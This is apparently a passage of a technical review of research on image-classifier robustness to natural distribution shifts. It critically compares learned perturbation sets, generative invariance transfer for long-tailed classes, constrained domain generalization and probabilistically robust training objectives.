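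The lighting model has a divergence of 65.8 and 256 latent dimensions, which gives a radius of at least 27, larger than the 17 used. Theorem 2 is even weaker, because H exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ for a CIFAR10-C pair of average divergence when half of the distribution is inside the ball.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) cite the theorems as evidence that learned sets approximate real shifts, and describe the bounds on the radius and the error as "two small constants". The bound on the radius isn't small for the trained models. The theorems show what an ideally trained conditional VAE would achieve, which is a reason to choose this kind of generator, but they establish almost nothing about the generators in the experiments.

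The training settings explain part of the gap. On CIFAR10-C, Wong and Kolter multiply the KL term by at most 0.01, so a large divergence adds little to the training loss. A higher weight would reduce the divergence but make the reconstructions less accurate. Fewer latent dimensions would reduce r, which grows roughly with the square root of their number. In the student project *Learning Image Perturbations from Examples*, Sheng and Wu cut the latent code for rotated digits from 784 numbers to one, and the digit still rotated as that number changed. In one dimension, a ball containing half of the distribution has a radius of 0.67. A single number would not be enough for 12 different corruptions, but 500 may be far more than necessary.

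### How closely the sets match real images

The evidence for the learned sets is therefore empirical. For each test pair, Wong and Kolter decode the encoder's mean code and use gradient steps to search the ball for a better match to x̃. They report an average squared error per pixel value of 0.005 for CIFAR10-C and 0.006 for lighting. The test photographs were not used to train the VAE, so these errors are evidence that it learned the changes.

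An error of 0.005 is still large by the standards of adversarial robustness. On a scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per value, or 18 steps out of 255. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the l2 distance is about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual attack radius of 0.5. The tutorial argues that the worst loss in the learned set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the observed images. This holds only if the set contains those images exactly. Otherwise, a classifier could classify every member of S(x) correctly and still misclassify the real foggy photograph.

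The true approximation error on CIFAR10-C is probably lower than 0.005. The gradient search ended at 0.006, slightly worse than its starting point, perhaps because its steps were too large. Codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution give an error of only 0.0006, compared with 0.005 for the mean code. In 500 dimensions, random draws almost never fall near the mean, so the decoder was trained on few codes from that region.

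This may also matter for the robustness tests. A pair with average divergence produces codes that typically lie at least 14 from the prior's centre, but the tests search within 10.2, a region from which the decoder seldom received codes in training. The sample images in the paper still look reasonable.

The likelihood test is harder to interpret. Random members of the CIFAR10-C set differ from x̃ by an average squared error of 0.029, and the most distant member that a search found differs by 0.17. Some of this difference is legitimate, because a blurred frog should look different from the same frog in snow. These figures cannot show how much of the rest comes from unrealistic images.

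Wong and Kolter also tested the method on MNIST, where they could define the true set exactly. For rotated, scaled and shifted digits, the approximation error was 0.11, with the help of decoder components designed to apply these transformations. For l-infinity noise, the errors were 0.25 and 0.27 with two networks. Independent noise has as many degrees of freedom as the image has pixels, so a generator cannot compress it into a simpler code.

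### Results on image corruptions

For CIFAR10-C, Wong and Kolter use 12 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three types of noise. This gives 600,000 training pairs. They compare three ways of using them: training directly on the corrupted images, training on random samples from the learned set, and adversarial training on the learned set with eps = 28. They also test classifiers trained without corrupted images. The held-out corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and increased saturation. The last two columns show accuracy under a gradient attack on z within the given radius. All figures are percentages.

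| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | Held-out corruptions | Attack, eps = 3.9 | Attack, eps = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Adversarial, l2 ball | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Corrupted images directly | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
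| Samples from learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Most of the gain on corrupted images comes from having examples of the corruptions. Training on them directly raises accuracy from 67.0% to 87.7%, and the learned set adds less than 3 points more. Random samples do as well as adversarial training here, which agrees with Robey and colleagues' results for average accuracy. The learned set also nearly restores the clean accuracy that direct training loses. The learning rate was tuned for direct training, so that choice does not favour the learned set.

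Part of the learned set's advantage may come from milder corruptions, since it also contains weaker versions and blends, while the direct method trains only on the highest severity. CIFAR10-C has four milder levels, and training on all five would have been a useful baseline. The AugMix row is weak evidence because Wong and Kolter could not reproduce the published performance with the public code.

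The differences under attack are much larger. At radius 10.2, accuracy is 17.8% with direct training, 43.4% with random samples and 55.6% with adversarial training. The paper's text compares 66% for adversarial training at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for direct training, but 17.8% is the result at radius 10.2, and direct training scored 37.2% at radius 3.9.

The attack searches the same learned set that the last two classifiers were trained on, which gives them an advantage over the others. Their training images came from this decoder, including any artefacts, while the directly trained classifier was trained only on the original corruptions. The fairest comparison is therefore between random samples and adversarial training, which use the same generator and differ by 12 points. Attacking through a second, independently trained generator would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from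 training on the first one's images.

The classifiers trained in norm balls support this suspicion. Although they were trained without corrupted images, they withstand the attack better than the classifier trained on the corruptions, by 11 to 14 points at radius 3.9. As with Gowal and colleagues' restyled faces, this suggests that the attack works partly through small, precisely chosen changes.

The radius also affects which corruptions the attack can use. Wong and Kolter found that each corruption falls within its own range of distances in latent space. A ball of radius 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion. The results at radius 3.9 therefore provide little evidence about robustness to weather corruptions. Even a radius of 10.2 excludes a quarter of the encoded images, and Wong and Kolter report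 no accuracy under attack for the full radius of 28.

### Results on lighting

The lighting experiment uses real photographs from the Multi-Illumination dataset, which Murmann and colleagues published in 2019. It contains about 1,000 indoor and other everyday scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task is to label every pixel with its material, such as wood or fabric. No lighting condition counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter train the VAE on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly in 30 test scenes. A radius of 7.35 covers half of the encoded lighting changes, and a radius of 17 covers all of them.

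| Training | Ordinary lighting changes | Attack, eps = 7.35 | Attack, eps = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting condition | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| All photographs directly | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Samples from learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

On this dataset, adversarial training raises accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs from 45.2% to 41.7%. On every measure, training on random samples from the learned set gives lower accuracy than training on the real photographs. With 25 real versions of each scene, the dataset may already cover lighting so well that generated images add more errors than variety.

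The gain under attack is 8.3 points at radius 17 but only 1.4 at 7.35. Wong and Kolter observe that at the full radius the attack begins to cast dark shadows that obscure objects, so some of the 8.3 points may come from pixels whose material nobody could identify from the image. On these results, training directly on the photographs is the better choice for someone who expects ordinary changes in lighting.

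The shadows are another reason not to prefer a large eps, since a set that is too large can cause the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in norm balls. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that could provide another check on a learned set. It compares how far a perturbation moves an image towards training images of other classes with the distance at which the label would change. In the paper's example, a change that turns a photograph of rose hips into another class scores higher than heavy noise, motion blur or a saturation change of the same l-infinity size. The measure requires only labelled images, not pairs, but it does not identify which harmless changes are likely to occur.

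### The cost of pairs and the alternatives

Pairs are easy to get when software produces the change, as with CIFAR10-C, but the same software can generate training images directly, so the learned set is less necessary there. Pairs for real snow would require photographing the same street from the same position with and without snow. The parked cars and pedestrians would differ between the photographs, and the VAE would learn those differences as part of the snow. Lighting in a still room is close to the ideal case because little else changes between photographs.

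The pairs don't have to include a clean original. When Wong and Kolter trained the CIFAR10-C model on pairs of corrupted versions of the same photograph, the approximation error after the search was 0.007, compared with 0.006 for pairs that included the original. But the divergence rose from 69 to 183, which makes the theorems even less informative. Training may not need many versions of each image either. On rotated, scaled and shifted digits, one fixed version per digit gave about the same approximation error as an unlimited supply, and with five, the other measures were about the same too. That decoder had the right kind of transformation built in, so a less specialized one may need more versions.

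When a formula for the change exists, it can work at least as well as a learned set. In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues tested digit classifiers on random combinations of rotation, shift and scaling. Accuracy was 21.9% without augmentation, 39.4% with samples from Wong and Kolter's learned set, and 41.4% with their own method, which searches over the parameters of the geometric formula. The learned set was 3 points better than their method on rotation alone and 8 points worse on shifts. Gokhale and colleagues emphasize that their method needs no examples of the test perturbation, only knowledge of its general type. Reassuringly, an outside group still got most of the exact formula's benefit from the learned set.

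Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, define a perturbation set using a network already trained for another image task, such as compression or increasing resolution, rather than pairs or a formula. The set contains every output the network can produce when changes to its weights stay within a limit, and they search it for outputs that are hard to classify. Combined with AugMix and a related method, this gave an average error of 7.83% on CIFAR10-C, compared with 10.90% for AugMix alone. That average covers all severities, so it is not directly comparable with Wong and Kolter's 90.3% accuracy at the highest severity. It does show that a broad perturbation set can work very well on these corruptions without training on examples of them.

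Calian and colleagues' theory requires that the perturbation set cover the corruptions that will occur and that none of its members change the true label. The coverage condition corresponds to Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property, but they have no equivalent of the label condition. Calian and colleagues checked coverage by measuring how well their networks could reproduce each CIFAR10-C corruption. To preserve labels, they limited how far an altered image could depart from the original in structural similarity, which is only a rough substitute for checking the labels.

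## Carrying learned invariance from common classes to rare ones: Zhou et al.

The methods described so far can apply one perturbation model to every class. Without such a model, a classifier has to learn invariance from the variation in its training data, and the examples of common classes usually vary much more than those of rare ones. A traffic-sign dataset may hold thousands of pictures of speed-limit signs in every kind of light but only five of a rarer sign. Dusk darkens both in the same way, so a classifier that has learned to ignore dusk on speed-limit signs could in principle ignore it on the rare sign too. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether neural networks do this and found that they do it poorly.

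Zhou et al. call a change class-agnostic if it applies similarly to images of any class, as a change in lighting usually does. A long-tailed dataset has a few large classes (the head) and many small ones (the tail).

### Measuring invariance class by class

A classifier is invariant to a change if its predicted probabilities stay the same. Zhou and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected KL divergence (eKLD):

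eKLD = E over x and z of [ KL( P(· | x), P(· | G(x, z)) ) ]

P(· | x) is the list of probabilities the classifier gives to the classes, and G(x, z) is a randomly transformed version of x. An eKLD of zero means complete invariance. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives one of them a probability of 90% before a rotation. If the probability falls to 80% afterwards, the divergence is about 0.04, and if it falls to 50%, about 0.37. The eKLD of a class is the average divergence over its test images.

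The measurement requires a known G, so Zhou et al. built datasets from Kuzushiji-49, which contains handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They made three versions, one with random rotations, one with random background brightness, and one with randomly thickened or thinned strokes. Each image received a single random change, so a class with five images shows only five rotations. They then deleted images until class size was inversely proportional to the square of the class's rank, with a minimum of five images per class. Of the 7,864 training images that remained, the largest class had 4,828, the tenth largest about 48, and roughly the last 20 classes five each. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes so that the results would not depend on which characters were common.

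On all three datasets, the classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes. Rebalancing the data with delayed resampling, which trains normally at first and draws all classes equally often in the later epochs, generally lowered the eKLD for classes of a given size but left a clear gap between large and small ones. Resampling shows the network the same five rotated characters more often, without adding new rotations.

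Small classes contain fewer original images as well as fewer rotations, and either could explain the result. In a control experiment, every class had five original images, and larger classes only had more transformed copies of them. The trend remained, which suggests that the variety of transformations itself matters.

The eKLD also depends on how well the classifier recognizes a class. If it barely recognizes a rare character, its predictions may shift under any change to the image, while a classifier that gives every image the same output would have a perfect eKLD of zero. Comparing only images that the classifier labels correctly would help separate poor invariance from poor recognition.

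### One transformation model for all classes

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, generative invariance transfer (GIT), learns the variation from the whole dataset and applies it to the small classes. It uses MUNIT, the network that Robey and colleagues trained on two unpaired collections. GIT uses the same dataset for both collections, so MUNIT learns to vary an image in the ways that images in the dataset differ from each other. MUNIT does not take class labels as input, but its training samples all classes equally often.

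One reason to expect a generator to transfer better than a classifier is that the input image already contains the features of its class, so the generator only has to learn what can change around them. Robey and colleagues' ImageNet-C test on held-out classes supports this.

During classifier training, GIT randomly selects about half of each batch. It transforms the selected images whose class has at most K training examples and keeps their labels. K was 25 for traffic signs and 500 for CIFAR-10. The researchers did not apply GIT to the rotated characters, because they knew of no network like MUNIT that had learned rotation. On the other two character datasets, they applied it to every class, and invariance became much more even across classes. The smallest classes improved most, while the largest could get worse, because they already had enough real variation and the harm from the generator's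 flaws outweighed the benefit.

The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, in per cent. All columns use delayed resampling. LDAM is a loss function for imbalanced data that enforces a margin between classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and iNaturalist has 8,142 species. iNaturalist is naturally long-tailed, and the researchers made the other datasets long-tailed by deleting images.

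| Dataset | Standard loss | Standard loss + GIT | LDAM | LDAM + GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 42.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Characters, stroke thickness | 39.5 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| iNaturalist | 57.6 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |

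GIT helped on every dataset except iNaturalist. The largest gain, 10.7 points on traffic signs, is partly due to a weak baseline, since standard training without resampling scored 68.9% there.

For the characters, Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on unlimited samples of the true transformation. With the standard loss, this added 14.1 points for stroke thickness, compared with 9.7 for GIT, but only 2.0 points for background brightness, compared with 7.8 for GIT. Since unlimited true background variation helped so little, most of GIT's gain on that dataset probably came from something else. The researchers suggest that MUNIT also learned natural variation in the handwriting.

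Accuracy drops when GIT transforms the large classes as well. Without the cutoff K, accuracy with the standard loss fell from 75.2% to 66.2% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 42.7% to 39.8%, which is worse than not using GIT at all. On CIFAR-10, GIT without the cutoff raised accuracy on small classes but sometimes lowered it on large ones. The cutoff reduced those losses and kept strong gains on the small classes. GIT also works poorly in training without resampling, where most of the images it transforms come from large classes. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of standard training from 70.7% to 67.1%.

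RandAugment, an off-the-shelf mixture of random image transformations that needs no generator, beat GIT by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100 with the standard loss, but GIT led by about 1 point on both with LDAM. RandAugment also produced the best CIFAR-100 result, 45.5%, though its settings were already tuned for CIFAR. The comparison does not cover traffic signs, so it is unclear whether GIT's largest gain on a real-image benchmark required a learned model.

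### Why classifiers don't share what they learn

Zhou and colleagues left the cause of the failure open, and Perin and Deny (2024) offer a theory of it in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright images of one digit. The networks did well on new images at familiar angles but much worse on the upright images they had not seen, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy improved when the rotations were more closely spaced.

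Their theory treats a very wide network as a kernel machine, which predicts an image's label from the training labels and a fixed measure of similarity between images. Take two digits, labelled +1 and −1, and place their rotated versions alternately around a circle. Fourier analysis splits the pattern of similarities around the circle into frequencies, each with a strength λ. The labels alternate, so they match the highest frequency, whose strength is λ_N. If one image is missing from training, the error in its predicted label is

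error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

An error below 1 still gives the right class. The error is small if λ_N is large, which tends to happen when the two digits look very different. It is also small if some other frequencies are very weak, which happens when neighbouring angles look nearly the same. The network is therefore interpolating between similar images, and does not learn from training on another digit at every angle that this digit can rotate too.

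Building the invariance into the network solves the problem. A convolutional network that averages over all positions in its last layer is invariant to shifts (with wrap-around at the edges) for every class, including classes that never appeared shifted during training. Perin and Deny's theory assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed as the network trains, and they concede that networks whose features change substantially might learn some symmetries.

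When only some classes vary in the training data, training also rewards the network for using the variation as a clue to the class. If only cats appear blurred, blur is evidence for a cat. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) found this effect in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, where they transformed the training images of only some classes. The networks mostly mistook transformed images from the other classes for classes that had been transformed in training. Accuracy on the other classes rose as more classes were transformed in training, strongly for blur but by only a few points for rotation.

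Adding foggy photographs of common signs to the training data may not help a classifier recognize a rare sign in fog, and could make it more likely to mistake the rare sign for a common one. If a perturbation model adds fog to all classes equally, fog no longer indicates that a sign is common.

### Large pretrained models and a counterexample

Pretraining on large datasets has not removed the problem. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, fine-tuned 11 pretrained models, including CLIP, on images of 54 kinds of object. When no class varied in training, changing the colour of the light lowered accuracy by 3 points on average. When half of the classes varied, the average gap for lighting colour was 50 points. The table describes this gap as the difference between the varied and unvaried classes, so the two figures may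 not be directly comparable. But the models started at about 83% accuracy, so improvement on the varied classes alone could not have produced a 50-point gap. Seeing coloured light on half of the classes must have made the models much worse on the others. Only classes very similar to the varied ones had smaller gaps.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches and other styles, and tested them on sketches of certain classes. A model trained without sketches scored 30.1%. Adding sketches of other classes lowered the score to 28.1% if those classes were also possible answers in the test, but raised it to 36.9% if they were not. This fits the idea that the model learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen sketched. Training on sketches of the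 test classes themselves gave 44.3%.

Work on long-tailed data supports this. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that adapting CLIP brings large gains on head classes and smaller ones on tail classes. It attributes part of this difference to full fine-tuning, which leaves the features of tail-class test images distributed differently from those of the training images. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on balanced CIFAR-100 and another on a long-tailed version, then compared maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The maps matched closely for head classes and much less for tail classes. In one example, the prediction "speedboat" relied largely on the surrounding water.

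The clearest counterexample comes from Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained each network with one of 18 transformations, such as rotation or blur. They then measured how far the transformation moved an image's internal representation, relative to the average distance between two random images. This ratio was 0.14 for the training objects and 0.15 for new objects, compared with about 0.4 for networks trained on other transformations. Invariance therefore carried over almost completely to new classes, but less well to random patterns, where the ratio was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for networks trained on other transformations.

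Two differences may reconcile this with Zhou and colleagues' results. In Speicher and colleagues' data, all classes were about equally large and equally varied. Speicher and colleagues also measured internal representations, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured final probabilities, which can change a lot for an image near the boundary between two classes. Images from a class with five training examples are probably often near such a boundary.

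### When the variation helps define the class

Like AdvMix, GIT relies on its changes to an image being irrelevant to the class. MUNIT learned to alter the colour of objects as well as their lighting and background. A car is still a car in another colour, but a recoloured lemon could look like a lime. Colour changes may partly explain why GIT failed on iNaturalist, where many species differ in little but colour. Zhou and colleagues suggest more generally that MUNIT was not powerful enough to preserve the distinctions between so many classes. They also found that mirroring images, a standard augmentation for photographs of objects, lowered accuracy on characters and traffic signs.

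Colour can vary within limits and still carry information. *Learning Data Augmentation with Online Bilevel Optimization for Image Classification* (2020) tests colour changes on BACH, a set of breast-tissue images. Random changes with the default CIFAR-10 settings significantly reduced accuracy, while changes learned for the task improved it. Adding the default changes to the best learned combination lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 49.7%.

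A feature that is a nuisance in one task can be the label in another. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to classify the background image, so the network learned to ignore the objects. When they retrained only its last layer to recognize the objects, it scored 15%, compared with 56% for a network that had never seen them.

A transformation can also harm a class other than the one it is applied to. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) studied random cropping, which raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it by up to 20% on some classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label pictures of wheels as "car". Much of the apparent damage came from ambiguous labels. For the 50 worst-affected classes, the average drop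 shrank from 5 points to 1 when any plausible label counted as correct. The solution to the remaining confusions is to crop cars less aggressively, and this kind of adjustment improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

Something similar may have happened when Zhou and colleagues removed GIT's cutoff on traffic signs. Only about 11 of the 43 classes had more than 25 training images. If only those classes had lost accuracy, they would have had to lose about 35 points each to produce the 9-point fall in balanced accuracy. It seems more likely that some transformed images of common signs came to resemble rare ones and the rare classes lost accuracy too.

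## Training objectives between the average and the worst case

Training objectives differ in how they use the varied versions of each image that a perturbation model G generates. MDA minimizes the average loss over these versions, while MRT and MAT aim to minimize the worst-case loss. Other objectives ignore a small share of the conditions, or keep the ordinary loss and require that predictions not change when G is applied.

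### Four objectives on one image

Suppose a two-class classifier, network A, receives a photograph of a stop sign and ten snowy versions of it, each made with an equally likely value of z. Its loss is 0.1 on the original and on five of the snowy versions, 0.2 on two more, and 0.3, 0.8 and 3.0 on the remaining three. Network B has a loss of 0.6 on all eleven images. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong label, so A mislabels two snowy versions and B mislabels none.

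| Quantity | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lowest bound that holds for 80% of versions | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Worst loss | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Loss on the original | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average change in prediction (KL divergence) | 0.30 | 0 |

A has the lower average loss, but B has the lower worst loss. The 80% bound favours A even more strongly than the average does, because it ignores both failures. An objective that ignores a few conditions can therefore be more lenient than the average.

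Constrained training uses the last two rows together. It minimizes the loss on the original, but only among networks whose predictions hardly change. Limiting the divergence to 0.025, a value used in the experiments below, rules out A and leaves B.

### Requiring predictions to stay the same

Robey and colleagues designed model-based domain generalization (MBDG) for domains, such as hospitals, that differ only through G, with labels unaffected. The aim is a low loss at the hardest hospital:

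minimize over h: max over z of E[ loss(h(G(X, z)), Y) ]

Call h invariant if h(G(x, z)) = h(x) for every z and almost every x. An invariant classifier has the same expected loss at every hospital, so the maximum disappears:

minimize over h: E[ loss(h(X), Y) ], subject to h(G(x, z)) = h(x) for all z

The two problems are equivalent only among invariant classifiers. The derivation doesn't show that the best classifier overall is one of them.

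Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so the method allows a small average divergence D(z) between the predictions before and after the change:

D(z) = E[ KL( h(X), h(G(X, z)) ) ] ≤ γ for all z

Each constraint then gets a multiplier λ(z), which acts as a price for violating it. This gives the dual problem:

maximize over λ ≥ 0: min over w of E[ loss(h(X), Y) ] + Σ over z of λ(z) · (D(z) − γ)

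If D(z) is above γ, the maximization can keep raising λ(z), so training has to reduce D(z). If D(z) is below γ, the best λ(z) is zero and only the ordinary loss matters.

For neural networks, the original and dual problems can have different optimal values. Robey and colleagues bound the difference by a sum of three terms. One is proportional to γ, another depends on how well the network can approximate arbitrary functions, and the last shrinks as the number of training images grows.

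The number of training hospitals does not appear in the bound, which cannot be right in general. If all those hospitals used the same stain, their constraints would rule out nothing, however many slides they supplied. The proof assumes that a classifier satisfying only the training hospitals' constraints cannot have a lower expected loss than the best classifier satisfying every hospital's, but fewer constraints can easily permit a lower loss.

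The practical algorithm uses a single λ for all domains. It learns G with MUNIT from the training domains alone, so it needs no images from the test domain. For each batch it does the following:

1. It gives each image x a random new style, which produces a restyled image x'.
2. It computes the ordinary loss on the originals and the average divergence D between the predictions for x and x'.
3. It takes one gradient step on the weights to reduce loss + λ · D.
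4. It updates the multiplier to max(0, λ + η · (D − γ)).

The default settings are η = 0.05 and γ = 0.025. With these, λ would rise by about 0.014 per step at network A's divergence of 0.30, but fall by only about 0.001 per step once the divergence reached zero. A convergence theorem covers a version that nearly solves the minimization over w before each update of λ. It does not cover this version, which takes a single gradient step instead.

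The table gives accuracy in per cent on domains left out of training. Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and FMoW (aerial images labelled by land use) come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts.

| Dataset | ERM | Best other baseline | MBDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 94.8 |
| FMoW | 51.3 | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| PACS, average of four domains | 83.0 | 83.7 | 85.6 |
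| ColoredMNIST, average of three domains | 36.7 | 40.7 | 68.5 |

The most convincing result is on Camelyon17, where the gain is large and the standard deviation between training runs fell from 9.9 points with ERM to 0.4. Colour and stain vary between hospitals, and MUNIT learned to change them. Standard image transformations, such as random colour changes, worked almost as well in place of MUNIT, so part of the gain does not depend on a learned G.

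On PACS, MBDG's improvement comes mostly from sketches, where it reached 85.2% and the best baseline 78.6%. On art paintings it scored 80.6%, below ERM's 83.2%. The average also depends on how researchers choose among trained models. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 85.5% for ERM on PACS. Its experiments used the same benchmarking software but selected models on held-out images from the training domains, whereas the MBDG experiments held out a whole domain. The difference between the two ERM averages is about as large as MBDG's lead over ERM.

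The ColoredMNIST task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Shape gives the right answer 75% of the time, while colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three domains. After training on the first two domains, ERM scored 10.0% on the third, the score expected of a classifier that relied only on colour. MBDG scored 63.5%. MUNIT had learned to turn a red 5 green, so MBDG's constraint discouraged the classifier from using colour.

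Much of MBDG's lead in that experiment seems to reflect how the baselines were trained and tuned. IRM scored 23.1% on the third domain, and V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, scored 10.1%. When Eastwood and colleagues began with some ordinary training before applying each method, IRM reached 69.7% and V-REx 71.6%, although neither uses a perturbation model.

Robey and colleagues also credit the adjustable λ, because a version with a fixed penalty scored only 27.2% on the third domain. But the pseudocode for that version also adds the generated images to the ordinary loss. Another version that adds them while still adjusting λ scored 33.2%. The added images may explain as much of the drop as the fixed penalty does.

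### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires a classifier to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. It needs a probability distribution over z and a tolerance ρ. The ρ-essential supremum of the loss is the smallest number u that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. For network A and ρ = 0.2, it is 0.3. Training should then solve

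minimize over w: E over (x, y) of [ ρ-ess sup over z of loss(h(G(x, z)), y) ]

At ρ = 0, this is the worst case, excluding conditions with probability zero. The paper formulates the problem for additive noise, but according to a footnote, the results also apply to more general perturbation models. All its experiments use noise in an l-infinity ball.

The ρ-essential supremum is hard to minimize, so the algorithm replaces it with an upper bound from finance, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). This is the average of the worst share ρ of the losses, and it can be computed as

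CVaR = min over a of [ a + (1/ρ) · E over z of max(0, loss − a) ]

For network A with ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.3, two losses exceed a, by 0.5 and 2.7. The excess averaged over the ten versions is therefore 0.32, and the total is 0.3 + 5 · 0.32 = 1.9. For each image, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations, adjusts a by gradient descent, and updates the network's weights using the losses above a.

This replacement changes which losses training emphasizes. The ρ-essential supremum leaves out A's two failures, while CVaR is the average of those two. The difference could matter a great deal for a learned G: if a few codes produce unreadable images, an objective that leaves out the highest losses can omit them, but CVaR makes the classifier train on them.

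Two theorems describe what ignoring a few perturbations could gain. The first concerns two normally distributed classes and perturbations drawn uniformly from an l2 ball of radius eps in d dimensions. The best linear classifier for the worst case has to allow for a shift of length eps towards the other class. With tolerance ρ, it only has to allow for a shift of about

eps · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the one direction that matters. For a small colour image with 3,072 values and ρ = 0.01, the shift is about 4% of eps, so robustness to 99% of perturbations barely reduces accuracy.

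Asking a model to withstand 99% of perturbations instead of all of them relaxes the requirement less when the perturbations have few controls. The same geometry gives a shift of 69% of eps in eight dimensions and 98% in one, so for a single control such as a rotation angle, the 99% requirement is nearly as demanding as the full one.

The second theorem shows that for any ρ₀ below one half, there is a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs about log₂(1/ρ₀) times as many training examples as ordinary learning, while learning with tolerance ρ₀ needs no more than ordinary learning. For ρ₀ = 0.01, the factor is about seven, up to a constant. The proof constructs a special family whose members differ only in tiny regions, so the theorem can't be used to predict the saving for neural networks. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) extends the theory with results on when these problems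 have a best classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The last column gives the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under at least 99% of perturbations. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Standard, with random noise | 94.2 | 91.2 | 1.1 | 79.2 |
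| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The new method leads adversarial training by 6 points in the last column and keeps almost all of the clean accuracy. It is less clear that CVaR explains these results. Robey and colleagues chose the tolerance ρ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to work better. A tolerance of 1 or more has no meaning as a share of perturbations. In the algorithm, it pushes the threshold a below every sampled loss, so the update becomes an ordinary average over 20 noisy copies. Robey and colleagues do not state which values they selected for the table.

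The second row should show what plain averaging achieves, but it looks wrong. A network trained on random noise should handle that noise better than one trained without it, and here it does no better. A working version of this baseline, with 20 noisy copies per image, would show whether concentrating on the worst losses helps.

### From perturbations to whole domains

Eastwood and colleagues apply the same idea to domains instead of perturbations of a single image. If the domains are hospitals, a classifier has an expected loss, or risk, at each hospital, and these risks form a distribution across the population of hospitals. Quantile risk minimization picks the classifier whose risk distribution has the lowest α-quantile. With α = 0.9, the chosen classifier has the lowest bound on risk that holds in 90% of hospitals. The method needs no perturbation model because the training domains supply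 the variation.

With few domains, the quantile has to be estimated from a smooth curve fitted to the observed risks. If the curve is a normal distribution, the quantile is

mean risk + Φ⁻¹(α) · standard deviation

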